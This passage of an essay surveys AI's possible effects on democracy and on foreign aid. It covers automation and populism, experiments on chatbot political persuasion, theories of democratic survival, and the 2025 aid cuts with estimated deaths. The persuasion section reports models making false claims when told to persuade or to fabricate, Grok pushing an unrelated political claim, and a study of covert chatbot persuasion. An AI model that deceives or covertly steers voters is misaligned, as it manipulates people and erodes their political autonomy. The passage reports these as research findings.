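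Office workers may react differently. In the survey by Jacobs, university graduates had about 39% lower odds of favouring a populist or right-wing party than non-graduates of similar age and income. Office jobs are also concentrated in large cities, which often lean left and have other employers, while a closed factory can ruin a small town. The American results on imports suggest that economic shocks push people further in the direction their area already leans. If so, unemployed accountants in London or Chicago would be more likely to demand a wealth tax than a ban on immigration. They might also blame AI companies, as many American voters did in November 2026.

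But graduates seem to be susceptible too. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* found that feeling threatened by technology affected graduates' party preferences, including their support for right-wing populists. A turn to the left would not necessarily protect democracy, since Hugo Chávez weakened Venezuela's courts while promising to help the poor.

Money alone may not prevent a backlash, because a basic income could keep people out of poverty and still leave them angry. Jacobs reviews earlier research which found that welfare payments did little to stop workers exposed to automation from shifting towards populists, possibly because the workers had lost status as well as income. In his own survey, only 26% of people valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, and a fifth of workers would refuse to leave theirs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

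### How persuasive AI is in conversation

AI could also influence voters who have kept their jobs. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published large experiments that tested whether AI models could change people's political views.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed policy issues with one of 19 AI models, usually for about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

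Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, so targeted arguments may be less dangerous than many people fear. The number of factual claims the model made mattered much more. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, but 29.7% of the claims it produced were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

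The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that honest arguments can work just as well, although a model trained only to persuade may make false claims anyway. Such training need not be expensive. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o.

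The experiments in *Nature*, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), were about real elections and assigned people to chat with a model that supported one of two leading candidates. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after chatting with a model that supported that candidate than with one that supported the rival. The participant numbers for Canada and Poland come from 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

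| Election | Participants | Gain for the more left-wing or liberal candidate | Gain for the more right-wing candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris: 3.1 points | Trump: 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney: 8.4 points | Poilievre: 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski: 9.5 points | Nawrocki: 6.3 points |

By comparison, political advertising probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both sets of experiments. Facts helped the models persuade people here too. When the researchers told the model in Canada to avoid facts, support for Poilievre rose by 2.5 points during the conversation instead of 7.2. In all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

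How long these effects last is less certain. In the American experiment, about a third of the change in how people rated the candidates remained after more than a month. But when Lin and colleagues directly compared the two groups at that point, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception was the intention to vote for Harris, which was still about 3 points higher.

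Newer models can beat very good human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research their topics. AI still moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It persuaded 48% of the people who had initially disagreed, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders. The advantage came mostly from speed and volume, and it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

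AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect was on people who already sympathized with the cause. A leader who wanted to pressure a court might therefore find AI more useful for mobilizing existing supporters than for winning new ones.

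### From a conversation to an election

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation. A campaign would first have to get voters to start one. Suppose that it persuaded 5% of voters to chat with its AI a month before the election, that each conversation raised the candidate's support by 2 points and that half of this lasted. The candidate's share of the national vote would rise by

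0.05 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points

and the other side could do the same.

The company that owns a popular chatbot would not have this problem, because people already use it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company might achieve. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

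The open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged them to talk about the economy. Those who did see it usually got a brief remark in a conversation about something else.

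The company would be easier to catch if its chatbot were more forceful. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and quickly became notorious. Users found even the subtle chatbot in the experiment more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Chatbots also have few easy opportunities to influence voters. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom to vote for.

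This is good evidence that the large effects in survey experiments do not carry over directly to elections, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that still matters. If half of all voters used a chatbot that moved them 1 point toward a candidate, that candidate would gain half a point and the rival would lose half a point. This 1-point change in the margin would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential result in Wisconsin, where the margin was 0.9 points. An election would probably be harder to influence than views on basic income, but a determined company could go further than the researchers did, for example by training its model to persuade as well as instructing it to. More people may also start asking chatbots for political advice.

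AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But politicians can undermine this by calling the AI biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economic policy among 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective. A leader who repeated the warning for years might weaken corrections more than a single message did.

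### From a populist vote to weaker institutions

Even if AI brought more populists to power, many would leave democracy largely intact. In a 2018 study of elected leaders around the world, Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk estimated that 23% of populists and 6% of other leaders caused significant democratic backsliding. Some of that difference may arise because populists often win in countries where institutions are already weak.

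How much a populist party can do depends on how much power an election gives it. Norway's Progress Party, one of the milder parties of the populist right, governed as a junior partner from 2013 to 2020 without weakening the courts. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote, but the electoral system gave it more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. Poland's Law and Justice party won a majority in 2015 that was too small to change the constitution. It still took control of the constitutional court through disputed appointments, but it lost power in the 2023 election.

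If AI moved 2% of voters to a radical party, the party might gain only a few seats in a country with proportional representation and coalition governments. In the United States, the same shift could decide who becomes president. The danger is greatest where a leader willing to break the rules already controls one of two large parties, because most of that party's ordinary supporters will vote for the leader anyway.

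The political scientist Larry Bartels argues that democracy usually erodes from the top, through leaders who do things their voters never asked for. When Hungarians elected Viktor Orbán in 2010, they were angry about a recession and a prime minister who had lied, and Orbán had not campaigned on a new constitution. If Bartels is right, AI could endanger democracy without turning voters against it. Widespread job losses could make them angry enough to replace the government, and whether democracy then eroded would depend on who was leading the opposition.

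## Why rich democracies have rarely collapsed and whether AI changes that

Angry voters and ambitious leaders are common, but in the twentieth century they very rarely destroyed democracy in a rich country. This record is the best evidence against the claim that AI would weaken liberal democracies. If wealth protects democracy and AI makes countries much wealthier, rich democracies might even become less likely to collapse.

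### The income threshold

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. No democracy fell in a country with income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, the year before a military coup there. The figure is in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Above that level, 32 democracies survived for a combined 736 years, while 39 of the 69 democracies in poorer countries fell.

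A democracy with a per capita income below $1,000 had a 12.5% chance of falling in any given year, so its expected lifespan was eight years. The chance was 1.9% for incomes between $4,001 and $5,000. Rich democracies also withstood recessions. Democracies with incomes below $2,000 went through a total of 107 years in which their economies shrank or stood still, and 12 democracies fell soon afterwards. Those with incomes above $7,000 also went through 107 such years, and none fell.

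The exact threshold means little, because it is the income of the richest democracy that had failed by then. The 736 years without a failure are more informative, but they don't rule out a modest risk. If the true risk had been 0.4% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that time. A risk of 0.4% a year adds up to about 8% over 20 years.

Wealth may not be what protects rich democracies either. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues found in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that the link between income and democracy disappeared once they controlled for lasting historical differences between countries. If they are right, extra income from AI would add no protection, though old democracies would keep whatever protection their history gives them.

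### Estimates for the United States

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated the risk of democratic breakdown from factors including each country's income, economic growth, democratic history and neighbours. The table shows the results for a country like the United States, using four sets of democracy ratings. The 20-year figures assume a constant yearly risk. Incomes are in 2011 prices.

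| Ratings | Risk of losing democratic status in a year | Risk over 20 years | Richest country to have lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 0.04% | 0.8% | Malaysia, 2014: $22,000 |
| Freedom House ("free" status) | 0.6% | 11% | Hungary, 2018: $26,000 |
| V-Dem (electoral democracy) | 0.07% | 1.4% | Hungary, 2018: $26,000 |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | 0.00002% | 0.0004% | Turkey, 2018: $19,000 |

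By Polity's ratings, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the risk to match Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup. Treisman again called the American risk extremely low in the published version of the study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023).

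The highest of these estimates is about 30,000 times the lowest, and no dataset covering two centuries could establish a risk as low as one in five million. The method's accuracy also depends on which measure of democracy is used. A simple version based on income and state capacity predicted the number of breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 almost exactly under three of the measures. Under V-Dem's measure, it predicted 19 breakdowns, but 40 occurred. Adding growth and democratic history raised that prediction to 46.

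A bigger problem for forecasting the effects of AI is that higher income and faster growth both lower the estimated risk in Treisman's method. An AI boom would therefore count as good for democracy even if it put most people out of work, because the method does not measure how much a government needs its citizens' labour.

### What has happened since

The old income threshold for democratic survival, set by Argentina in 1975, no longer holds. Argentina's per capita income that year was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $12,700 in 2011 dollars after adjusting for US inflation, and Hungary lost its democratic status at about twice that level. But Hungarian voters then removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026, after 16 years in power. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) calls the country a potentially significant case of recovery after serious backsliding.

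Whether American democracy has broken down depends on the definition. Polity rated the United States below its threshold for democracy in 2020, and its publisher still did so in January 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Treisman considered the 2020 rating inconsistent with Polity's own rules. In December 2025, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt wrote in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* that the country had descended into competitive authoritarianism, in which parties still compete in elections but the government routinely abuses its power. V-Dem still counted the country as an electoral democracy.

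The November 2026 midterms supported the more optimistic view. The president's party lost heavily in both houses of Congress, and McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, concluded that the president's autocratic project was winding down. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee notes that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and that redrawing electoral districts did not save the president's party. Beauchamp (2026), in *The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong*, expects a different kind of threat in 2027. A government that has lost an election can still do a lot of damage to the courts and the civil service before it leaves office.

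### Why income might protect democracy

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from seizing power. Suppose two parties each receive half of the national income under democracy, and the winner of a violent struggle would take all of it. In a poor country, gaining the other half might lift the winner from hunger to comfort. In a rich country it buys luxuries, while a failed coup still leads to prison or death. A fight would also destroy more in a rich country, and rebuilding would take longer.

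This works only if extra money loses its value quickly enough. Under the logarithmic formula that economists often use, doubling an income is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, so the prize never shrinks. But if the value of an income c is −1/c, then

gain from taking the other half = 1 ÷ national income

and a country that is ten times richer offers a tenth of the prize.

Wealth from AI would lower the stakes of elections only if people whose party lost stayed comfortable. Today most of them keep their jobs and homes. If their income came from the state instead, a hostile government could take all of it. AI owners would also have more to lose, because they would face demands for higher taxes. The incentive to steal an election could therefore grow even if average income rose tenfold.

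Education also helps democracies survive, though Przeworski and Limongi found that it mattered much less than income. This protection would fade slowly, because a country that automated its office work would still have educated adults for decades, even if fewer young people studied.

Kaufman (2025) adds in *Democratic Resilience in the United States* that rich countries have larger middle classes and more varied private sectors. A business owner who doesn't depend on the government can fund an opposition newspaper, and a worker with many possible employers can risk joining a protest. AI threatens this protection most directly, because it could leave people dependent on the state and a few large companies.

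Owners may also tolerate democracy more readily if they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then can't tax them as heavily. Von Knebel cites the immobility of oil as one reason the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian. AI wealth is partly mobile, because a company can copy a model to another country in minutes but can't move a data centre or the power station that feeds it. Greater mobility gives owners less reason to fear voters, but it also reduces the tax voters can collect from them.

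Of the things that protect a democracy, its age is the one AI is least able to remove. Leaving aside foreign occupation, Treisman found no democracy that had failed after more than 52 years. Nobody is sure why age helps. People may keep democratic habits long after the economy that encouraged them has changed. Or old democracies may have survived because their conditions always favored democracy. If one of those conditions was the need for workers, which AI could reduce, their long survival is less reassuring.

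### Rich oil states

Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that received at least half their income from oil. Their finding therefore does not cover the economies that most resemble a future economy whose income comes from AI.

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are rich and have well-educated citizens, but none is a democracy. Kuwait came closest, with an elected assembly that could question ministers until the emir suspended it in 2024. Foreigners without political rights do most of the work in these countries, much as machines might elsewhere. The state supports many citizens through public jobs and benefits, so they can live very well and still have little say in government.

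Wealth and education therefore do not necessarily produce democracy where rulers have their own income. We can learn little from these cases, or from most of the evidence on oil, about what would happen to an established democracy such as Norway. In Treisman's estimates, democracies with more oil and gas revenue broke down more often when breakdown was measured by Freedom House's ratings, which begin in the 1970s, but there was no clear effect on the other measures.

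### Breakdown and erosion

Backsliding does not always end in breakdown, and unless it does, voters can still remove the government. In the United States, for example, Congress's constraints on the president fell in 2025 to their lowest level in over 100 years, according to Nord and colleagues, but voters could still defeat the governing party a year later.

Wealth protects democracies much less against erosion than against collapse. Rau and Stokes counted 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. National income had no clear effect in some of their models and a weak one in others. Their study did link erosion to inequality. In their simplest model, a democracy as unequal as Sweden has a 4% chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year, compared with 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for one as unequal as South Africa.

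Some researchers doubt that inequality causes democracies to break down. Treisman found no link between the two, and Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence across countries that inequality lowers the quality of democracy. They argue that the rich have little reason to undermine a system that protects their property. If they are right, AI owners would also have little reason to do so, as long as voters did not try to take much of their wealth.

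The argument about people abroad depends only on rich democracies eroding, not on their collapsing. A government that holds fair elections can still cut aid, close its borders or arm a dictator, and it can do so more easily if the courts and legislature are weak. Most of the argument could therefore hold even if Treisman's low estimates of the risk of breakdown are correct.

Erosion is easier to reverse, however. The periods of erosion that Rau and Stokes identified lasted nine years on average, and voters in Poland and Hungary ended theirs in elections. But Kaufman finds that few, if any, countries have regained their earlier quality of democracy. Even temporary erosion can permanently harm someone abroad who depends on a foreign-funded clinic.

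### How AI could strengthen democracy

Citizens can already use AI in some helpful ways without anyone's permission, such as asking a chatbot whether a minister's claim is true or how a bill would affect them. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that easy checking could discourage politicians from making dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions improved participants' knowledge and their ability to tell true information from false. But the gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search, and search engines did not prevent the current wave of autocratization.

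AI may help more with work that few people would do by hand. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious ones and makes the results public. AI could also give an opposition politician or local reporter expert analysis that only ministries and large companies can afford today. Page adds that the AI has to serve its users' interests, which requires competition and transparency among AI companies. An incumbent who disliked the scrutiny could stop publishing the records or tell supporters that the AI was biased.

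AI can also help people with different views find common ground. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, most of them in small groups that discussed political questions. Each member wrote down an opinion, and the system drafted several group statements and put forward the one it predicted would have the broadest support. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

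Governments have since begun to use AI in real consultations. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme that collects residents' views online and uses Anthropic's Claude and other tools to make sense of them. This is a more modest task than mediation, and residents still depend on officials to act on what they say. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a tension between including more people and keeping the discussion authentic. A mayor who needs opponents' support to get a housing plan approved has more to gain from compromise than a leader with a secure majority, who has little reason to seek it and may allow consultation only on harmless questions.

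Incumbents have the clearest reason to use AI to improve public services, since voters may reward them for shorter queues and fewer lost forms. George and Klaus cite a 2024 survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. In a 2025 survey of Californians, however, only 4% said AI had significantly improved their access to public services, and 37% did not know. Better services could restore trust in democracy, but they could also make an authoritarian leader more popular.

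Governments will probably be quicker to adopt AI that helps them govern than AI that helps others hold them to account. Courts, opposition parties, newspapers and city councils have more reason to adopt tools for scrutinizing the government, but they have less money and often need the government's data.

### Whether institutions can adapt in time

Voters, workers and soldiers keep most of their leverage until machines can replace them. If that takes 20 years, Americans will vote in five presidential elections first, but if it takes five years, they may vote in only one. Pournaras and colleagues say parliaments and regulators are already struggling to keep up with technology. Courts are often slower, because judges must wait for someone to bring a case and appeals can take years. Amending the American constitution normally requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and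 three-quarters of the states.

Institutions can often block an action much faster than they can build a new safeguard. South Korea's legislators voted down martial law within hours, but designing a system for inspecting automated police would take years. Legislators would have to start before most people felt a need for it.

Hungary shows that a government with a large enough majority can move quickly. Within about four months of taking office, Péter Magyar's government had closed an agency that Orbán's party had used to intimidate civil society groups, according to Carothers, and set up another to recover stolen public assets. It could do this because Magyar's party, like Orbán's before it, had won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Making such majorities harder to win protects a country against capture, but it also slows the work of repairing institutions and preparing for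 AI.

The order in which AI replaces people also matters. If it replaces office workers several years before police and soldiers, voters will have a warning while the government still needs people to enforce its orders. But reforms passed in those years would have to survive after the government no longer needed those people, which is a reason to give citizens shares in AI companies and not just promise them benefits.

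## Foreign aid when donor democracies weaken

Foreign aid is unusually easy to cut because its recipients cannot vote in the donor country. They depend on that country's legislatures, courts, aid agencies and charities to defend the money.

### How institutions protect aid

In the United States, Congress decides each year how much to spend on aid. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 forbids presidents to withhold that money just because they disagree with Congress. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and if Congress does not agree within 45 days, the government must spend the money. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), founded in 1961, had its own experts and overseas offices, and the charities, churches and farmers that worked with it lobbied for its budget.

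These protections held during Donald Trump's first term. He repeatedly asked Congress to cut foreign aid by around a third, and Congress refused. In 2019 his officials planned to cancel about $4 billion of aid late in the financial year, but dropped the plan after senior members of both parties objected.

Aid has less protection in some healthy democracies. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass whatever aid budget it likes. A 2015 law sets a target of 0.7% of national income, but a government that misses it only has to explain to Parliament why.

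### How the United States closed USAID

Trump froze foreign aid on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. A stop-work order followed on 24 January, according to *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026). Officials soon let some life-saving services resume, but their waiver for HIV programmes excluded most prevention.

A new president may review aid and can often end individual contracts. The president had less clear authority to abolish USAID, because Congress had established it in law as an independent agency. In February the administration put most of USAID's staff on leave anyway. It also dismissed the agency's inspector general, a day after his office had warned that the freeze made it hard to track $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. On 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was cancelling 83%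 of USAID's programmes. The agency closed on 1 July, and the State Department took over what was left.

Courts slowed the cuts to foreign aid but did not stop them. In March the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, left in place an order for the administration to pay aid groups about $2 billion for work they had already done. A district judge then found that the administration had probably broken the law by refusing to spend what Congress had approved, but he did not restore the cancelled contracts. In August an appeals court ruled that aid groups had no right to sue over the withheld money.

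Later that month, Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion. He asked so late in the financial year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considers this tactic illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion while the case continued.

In July 2025 Congress approved one large cut, cancelling almost $8 billion of foreign aid but sparing $400 million for PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme, as *Consequences of United States funding suspensions on community‐led HIV services* notes. That cut was lawful, whatever its effects, but the administration held back more than Congress had agreed to. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington, calculates that Congress cut only $500 million from a global health budget of $10 billion, while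 actual health spending fell by $3.1 billion compared with 2024, though by only $0.8 billion compared with 2023. Officials could also deprive a programme of money without cancelling anything. Between late January and the end of September, they made only one new relief award of more than $2 million from the main disaster account.

Weaker checks on the president mattered most for how quickly the administration cut aid and whether it spent money that Congress had already approved. Congress could have defended its powers by blocking the president's nominees until he released the money. But if it had agreed with him, it could have closed USAID legally, and recipients would have lost the same services a little later. In early 2026 Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health, far more than Trump had requested, but it did not bring USAID back.

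### How much each donor cut

Members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of 34 mostly rich donors, gave $174.3 billion in 2025. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), that was 23.1% less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, the largest fall on record. The table shows the five biggest donors, and its last column compares expected aid in 2026 with aid in 2023. The figures for individual countries are projections from late 2025, quoted in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, and the total is calculated from the OECD's yearly changes.

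| Donor | Aid in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Expected change from 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $29.1 billion | −17.4% | −36.0% |
| United States | $29.0 billion | −56.9% | −56.1% |
| United Kingdom | $17.2 billion | −10.8% | −38.9% |
| Japan | $16.2 billion | −5.6% | No figure |
| France | $14.5 billion | −10.9% | −18.5% |
| All members | $174.3 billion | −23.1% | About −35% |

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014. Sixteen members plan to cut a combined $12 billion, while seventeen plan increases totaling only $0.7 billion. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa, which fell by 26.3% in 2025, would fall by a further 11.6%.

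Health is losing more aid than any other sector. The OECD expects health aid to be 29% to 46% lower in 2026 than in 2024, and aid for malaria control to be as much as 60% lower. Malawi, which gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, could lose half of its direct health aid. Support for courts, journalists and civil society is also shrinking, which could weaken outside pressure on abusive governments.

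Some of the lost aid would never have reached a poor country, because donors can count part of what they spend on refugees at home as aid. The OECD gives lower refugee costs as a main reason that aid from Ireland, Poland and Czechia fell.

### Was democratic decline the cause?

The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall in aid in 2025, the year V-Dem stopped counting it as a liberal democracy. The other members' combined aid fell by only 8% or 9%. This is consistent with backsliding leading to deep cuts, but one country's case is not enough to establish that. Cuts in aid to Ukraine also made up more than a fifth of the American fall, and much of that aid had come from special wartime budgets that another president might not have renewed either.

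Comparing Trump's two terms is more informative. He wanted deep aid cuts in both, but got them only in the second, when Congress and the courts restrained him less. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of weaker restraints, because his party had also turned against aid by then.

The other large donors cut aid without any comparable damage to their institutions. *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes major donors cutting aid while giving priority to military spending. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. By 2026, it was on course to have cut aid by well over a third in three years. Parliament and the courts did not prevent this, but the slower timetable gave health ministries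 abroad some warning.

Aid has fallen for three years in a row only once before, from 1992 to 1995. Democracy was spreading then, but the Cold War had ended, and donors no longer needed to compete with the Soviet Union for allies. Rivalry between donors may therefore matter as much to aid budgets as the health of their democracies. If it does, competition with China over AI could lead even a weakened democracy to keep paying governments it wants on its side, though the aid would not necessarily go to the people who need it most.

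Some less democratic governments gave more. Hungary, in Viktor Orbán's last full year in power, raised its aid by 45.7% from a low base. Aid rose by 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates and by 23.4% in Qatar. These increases are far too small to fill the gap. Twelve donors outside the committee, including the Emirates and Qatar, gave a combined $13.3 billion in 2025, an increase of less than $1 billion from the year before, while the United States cut its aid by almost $40 billion. Aid from an autocracy also depends on its ruler's interest in giving it, and Kuwait's aid fell by a fifth.

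### Populist parties and aid

Populist radical-right parties usually want to spend less on foreigners, and AI could bring more of them to power if job losses push voters towards them. In a 2021 study of many OECD donors, Tobias Heinrich, Yoshiharu Kobayashi and Edward Lawson found that aid fell when hostility to elites or to immigrants grew, but that populism itself did not have this effect. If voters see aid as a project of the elite, anger at AI billionaires could reduce it, even though the billionaires have little to do with aid.

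These parties also change what aid is for. Another 2021 study, by Julian Bergmann, Christine Hackenesch and Daniel Stockemer, found that European governments gave migration control more weight in their aid policies when the radical right was strong. A government with that aim may pay a poor country's border police and count some of the cost as aid.

Radical-right parties do not always bring large aid cuts when they gain power. Norway kept giving about 1% of its national income in aid while the Progress Party was in government. Sweden's government, which has relied on the Sweden Democrats since 2022, abandoned the country's 1% target but gave 0.85% in 2025, more than the year before. Germany made a large cut that year under mainstream parties. Coalition partners and long-standing public support for aid seem to limit what one party can do.

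### Projected deaths

The most widely quoted estimate of what the cuts could do comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in *The Lancet*. They studied 133 low- and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021 and sorted them each year into four groups, from those where USAID spent less than $1.97 per person to those where it spent at least $7.10. A statistical model then compared death rates between the groups, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for factors such as income, sanitation and health spending. For each group it gives

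rate ratio = death rate with that level of funding ÷ death rate with little or no funding

The ratio for the best-funded group was 0.85, or 15% fewer deaths after adjusting for age. The reduction was 32% for deaths of children under five and 65% for deaths from HIV/AIDS. Deaths from injuries, which USAID had little power to prevent, were not significantly linked to its funding. Cavalcanti and colleagues then used the model to estimate how many people would have died without USAID, and concluded that it had prevented 91.8 million deaths, or 7% of the total.

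The study also compared a future in which funding stayed at its 2023 level with one in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and then stopped. It projected 14.1 million more deaths by 2030 in the second scenario (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million children under five. The United States has not followed that scenario, since it still pays for much of its HIV programme and other health work. The scenario also assumes that other donors and local governments replace none of the money.

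*Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disputes the estimate of how many deaths USAID had prevented. Its writer, Aaron Brown, calculates that if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, only 79 million more people would have died, fewer than USAID alone supposedly saved. He concedes that the figure rises to 160 million after adjusting for population ageing, but finds it absurd that one agency could account for 58% of that. He also points to a 2026 study by researchers from the institutions behind the original estimate, which linked high levels of aid from all donors to a 23% reduction in deaths. It would be odd for USAID, which provided only about a sixth of that aid, to achieve a 15% reduction alone.

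Each percentage compares well-funded countries with poorly funded ones, so the two are not shares of a single total. But Brown is probably right that the first study overstates USAID's effect. Countries that received a lot from USAID often received a lot from other donors too, and the main model does not separate USAID's effect from theirs. Aid in general, or governments that were good at attracting it, may therefore have saved some of the 91.8 million lives.

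A post on the forum LessWrong, *i tried reproducing that lancet study about usaid cuts*, ran a much simpler version of the study's analysis. More funding was still associated with fewer deaths, but the association was no longer statistically significant when the post grouped countries separately for each year or used a different type of regression. A commenter replied that mixed results were to be expected because leaving out all the original controls had weakened the test. The dispute is hard to settle because the Lancet team published neither its code nor its assembled dataset.

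The Center for Global Development starts from the money instead:

lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut

It estimates that American health aid saves one life for every $3,457, so the $3.1 billion fall in health spending implies about 900,000 deaths. The table compares this approach with the others. All the figures are projections rather than counts of actual deaths.

| Estimate | Cuts assumed | Deaths |
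|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | USAID loses 83% of its funding in 2025 and all of it from 2026 | 1.8 million in 2025, 14.1 million by 2030 |
| The 2026 study of all aid | Aid from all donors falls by about 11% a year | 9.4 million by 2030 |
| Center for Global Development | The actual fall in American spending in the 2025 financial year | 0.5 to 1 million in a year |
| Brooke Nichols, Boston University | The end of USAID | About 0.8 million in a year |

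Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the precise numbers should be treated with caution but that "people will die in large numbers". The lower estimates are more credible because they follow actual spending, but they still assume that the money cut would have saved as many lives per dollar as aid does on average. Fewer people would die than estimated if officials protected the most effective programmes, and the Center for Global Development finds that they did so to some extent.

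### What observers have recorded so far

HIV programmes have the best data. Honermann and colleagues analysed reports from more than 31,000 clinics and community services that PEPFAR supports, and found that the number of people on treatment fell by only 1.3% between late 2024 and late 2025. Many patients already had months of pills at home, and governments prioritised maintaining the supply.

Other services shrank much more. PEPFAR-supported programmes carried out 14.7 million fewer HIV tests in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of 18%. The number of people starting treatment and the number of frontline health workers both fell by 24%, and 33% fewer people began taking preventive drugs. Some of these falls may be due to missing reports. Among clinics that reported every quarter, tests fell by 6% and new diagnoses by 13%. A drop in diagnoses is bad news if infections have not fallen as fast, because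 people who don't know they have HIV can't be treated and may infect others.

UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS in 2025 and 1.2 million were newly infected, both the lowest figures in more than 30 years. These figures are hard to reconcile with the most alarming forecasts for the first year of the aid cuts. The journalist Jennifer Rigby reported in June 2026 that countries had stepped in to keep treatment going but had coped less well with the cuts to prevention. However, the UNAIDS figures are also estimates from a model. Untreated HIV usually takes years to kill, and Frontline AIDS, a campaign group, warns that the figures may not yet capture the full effect of the cuts.

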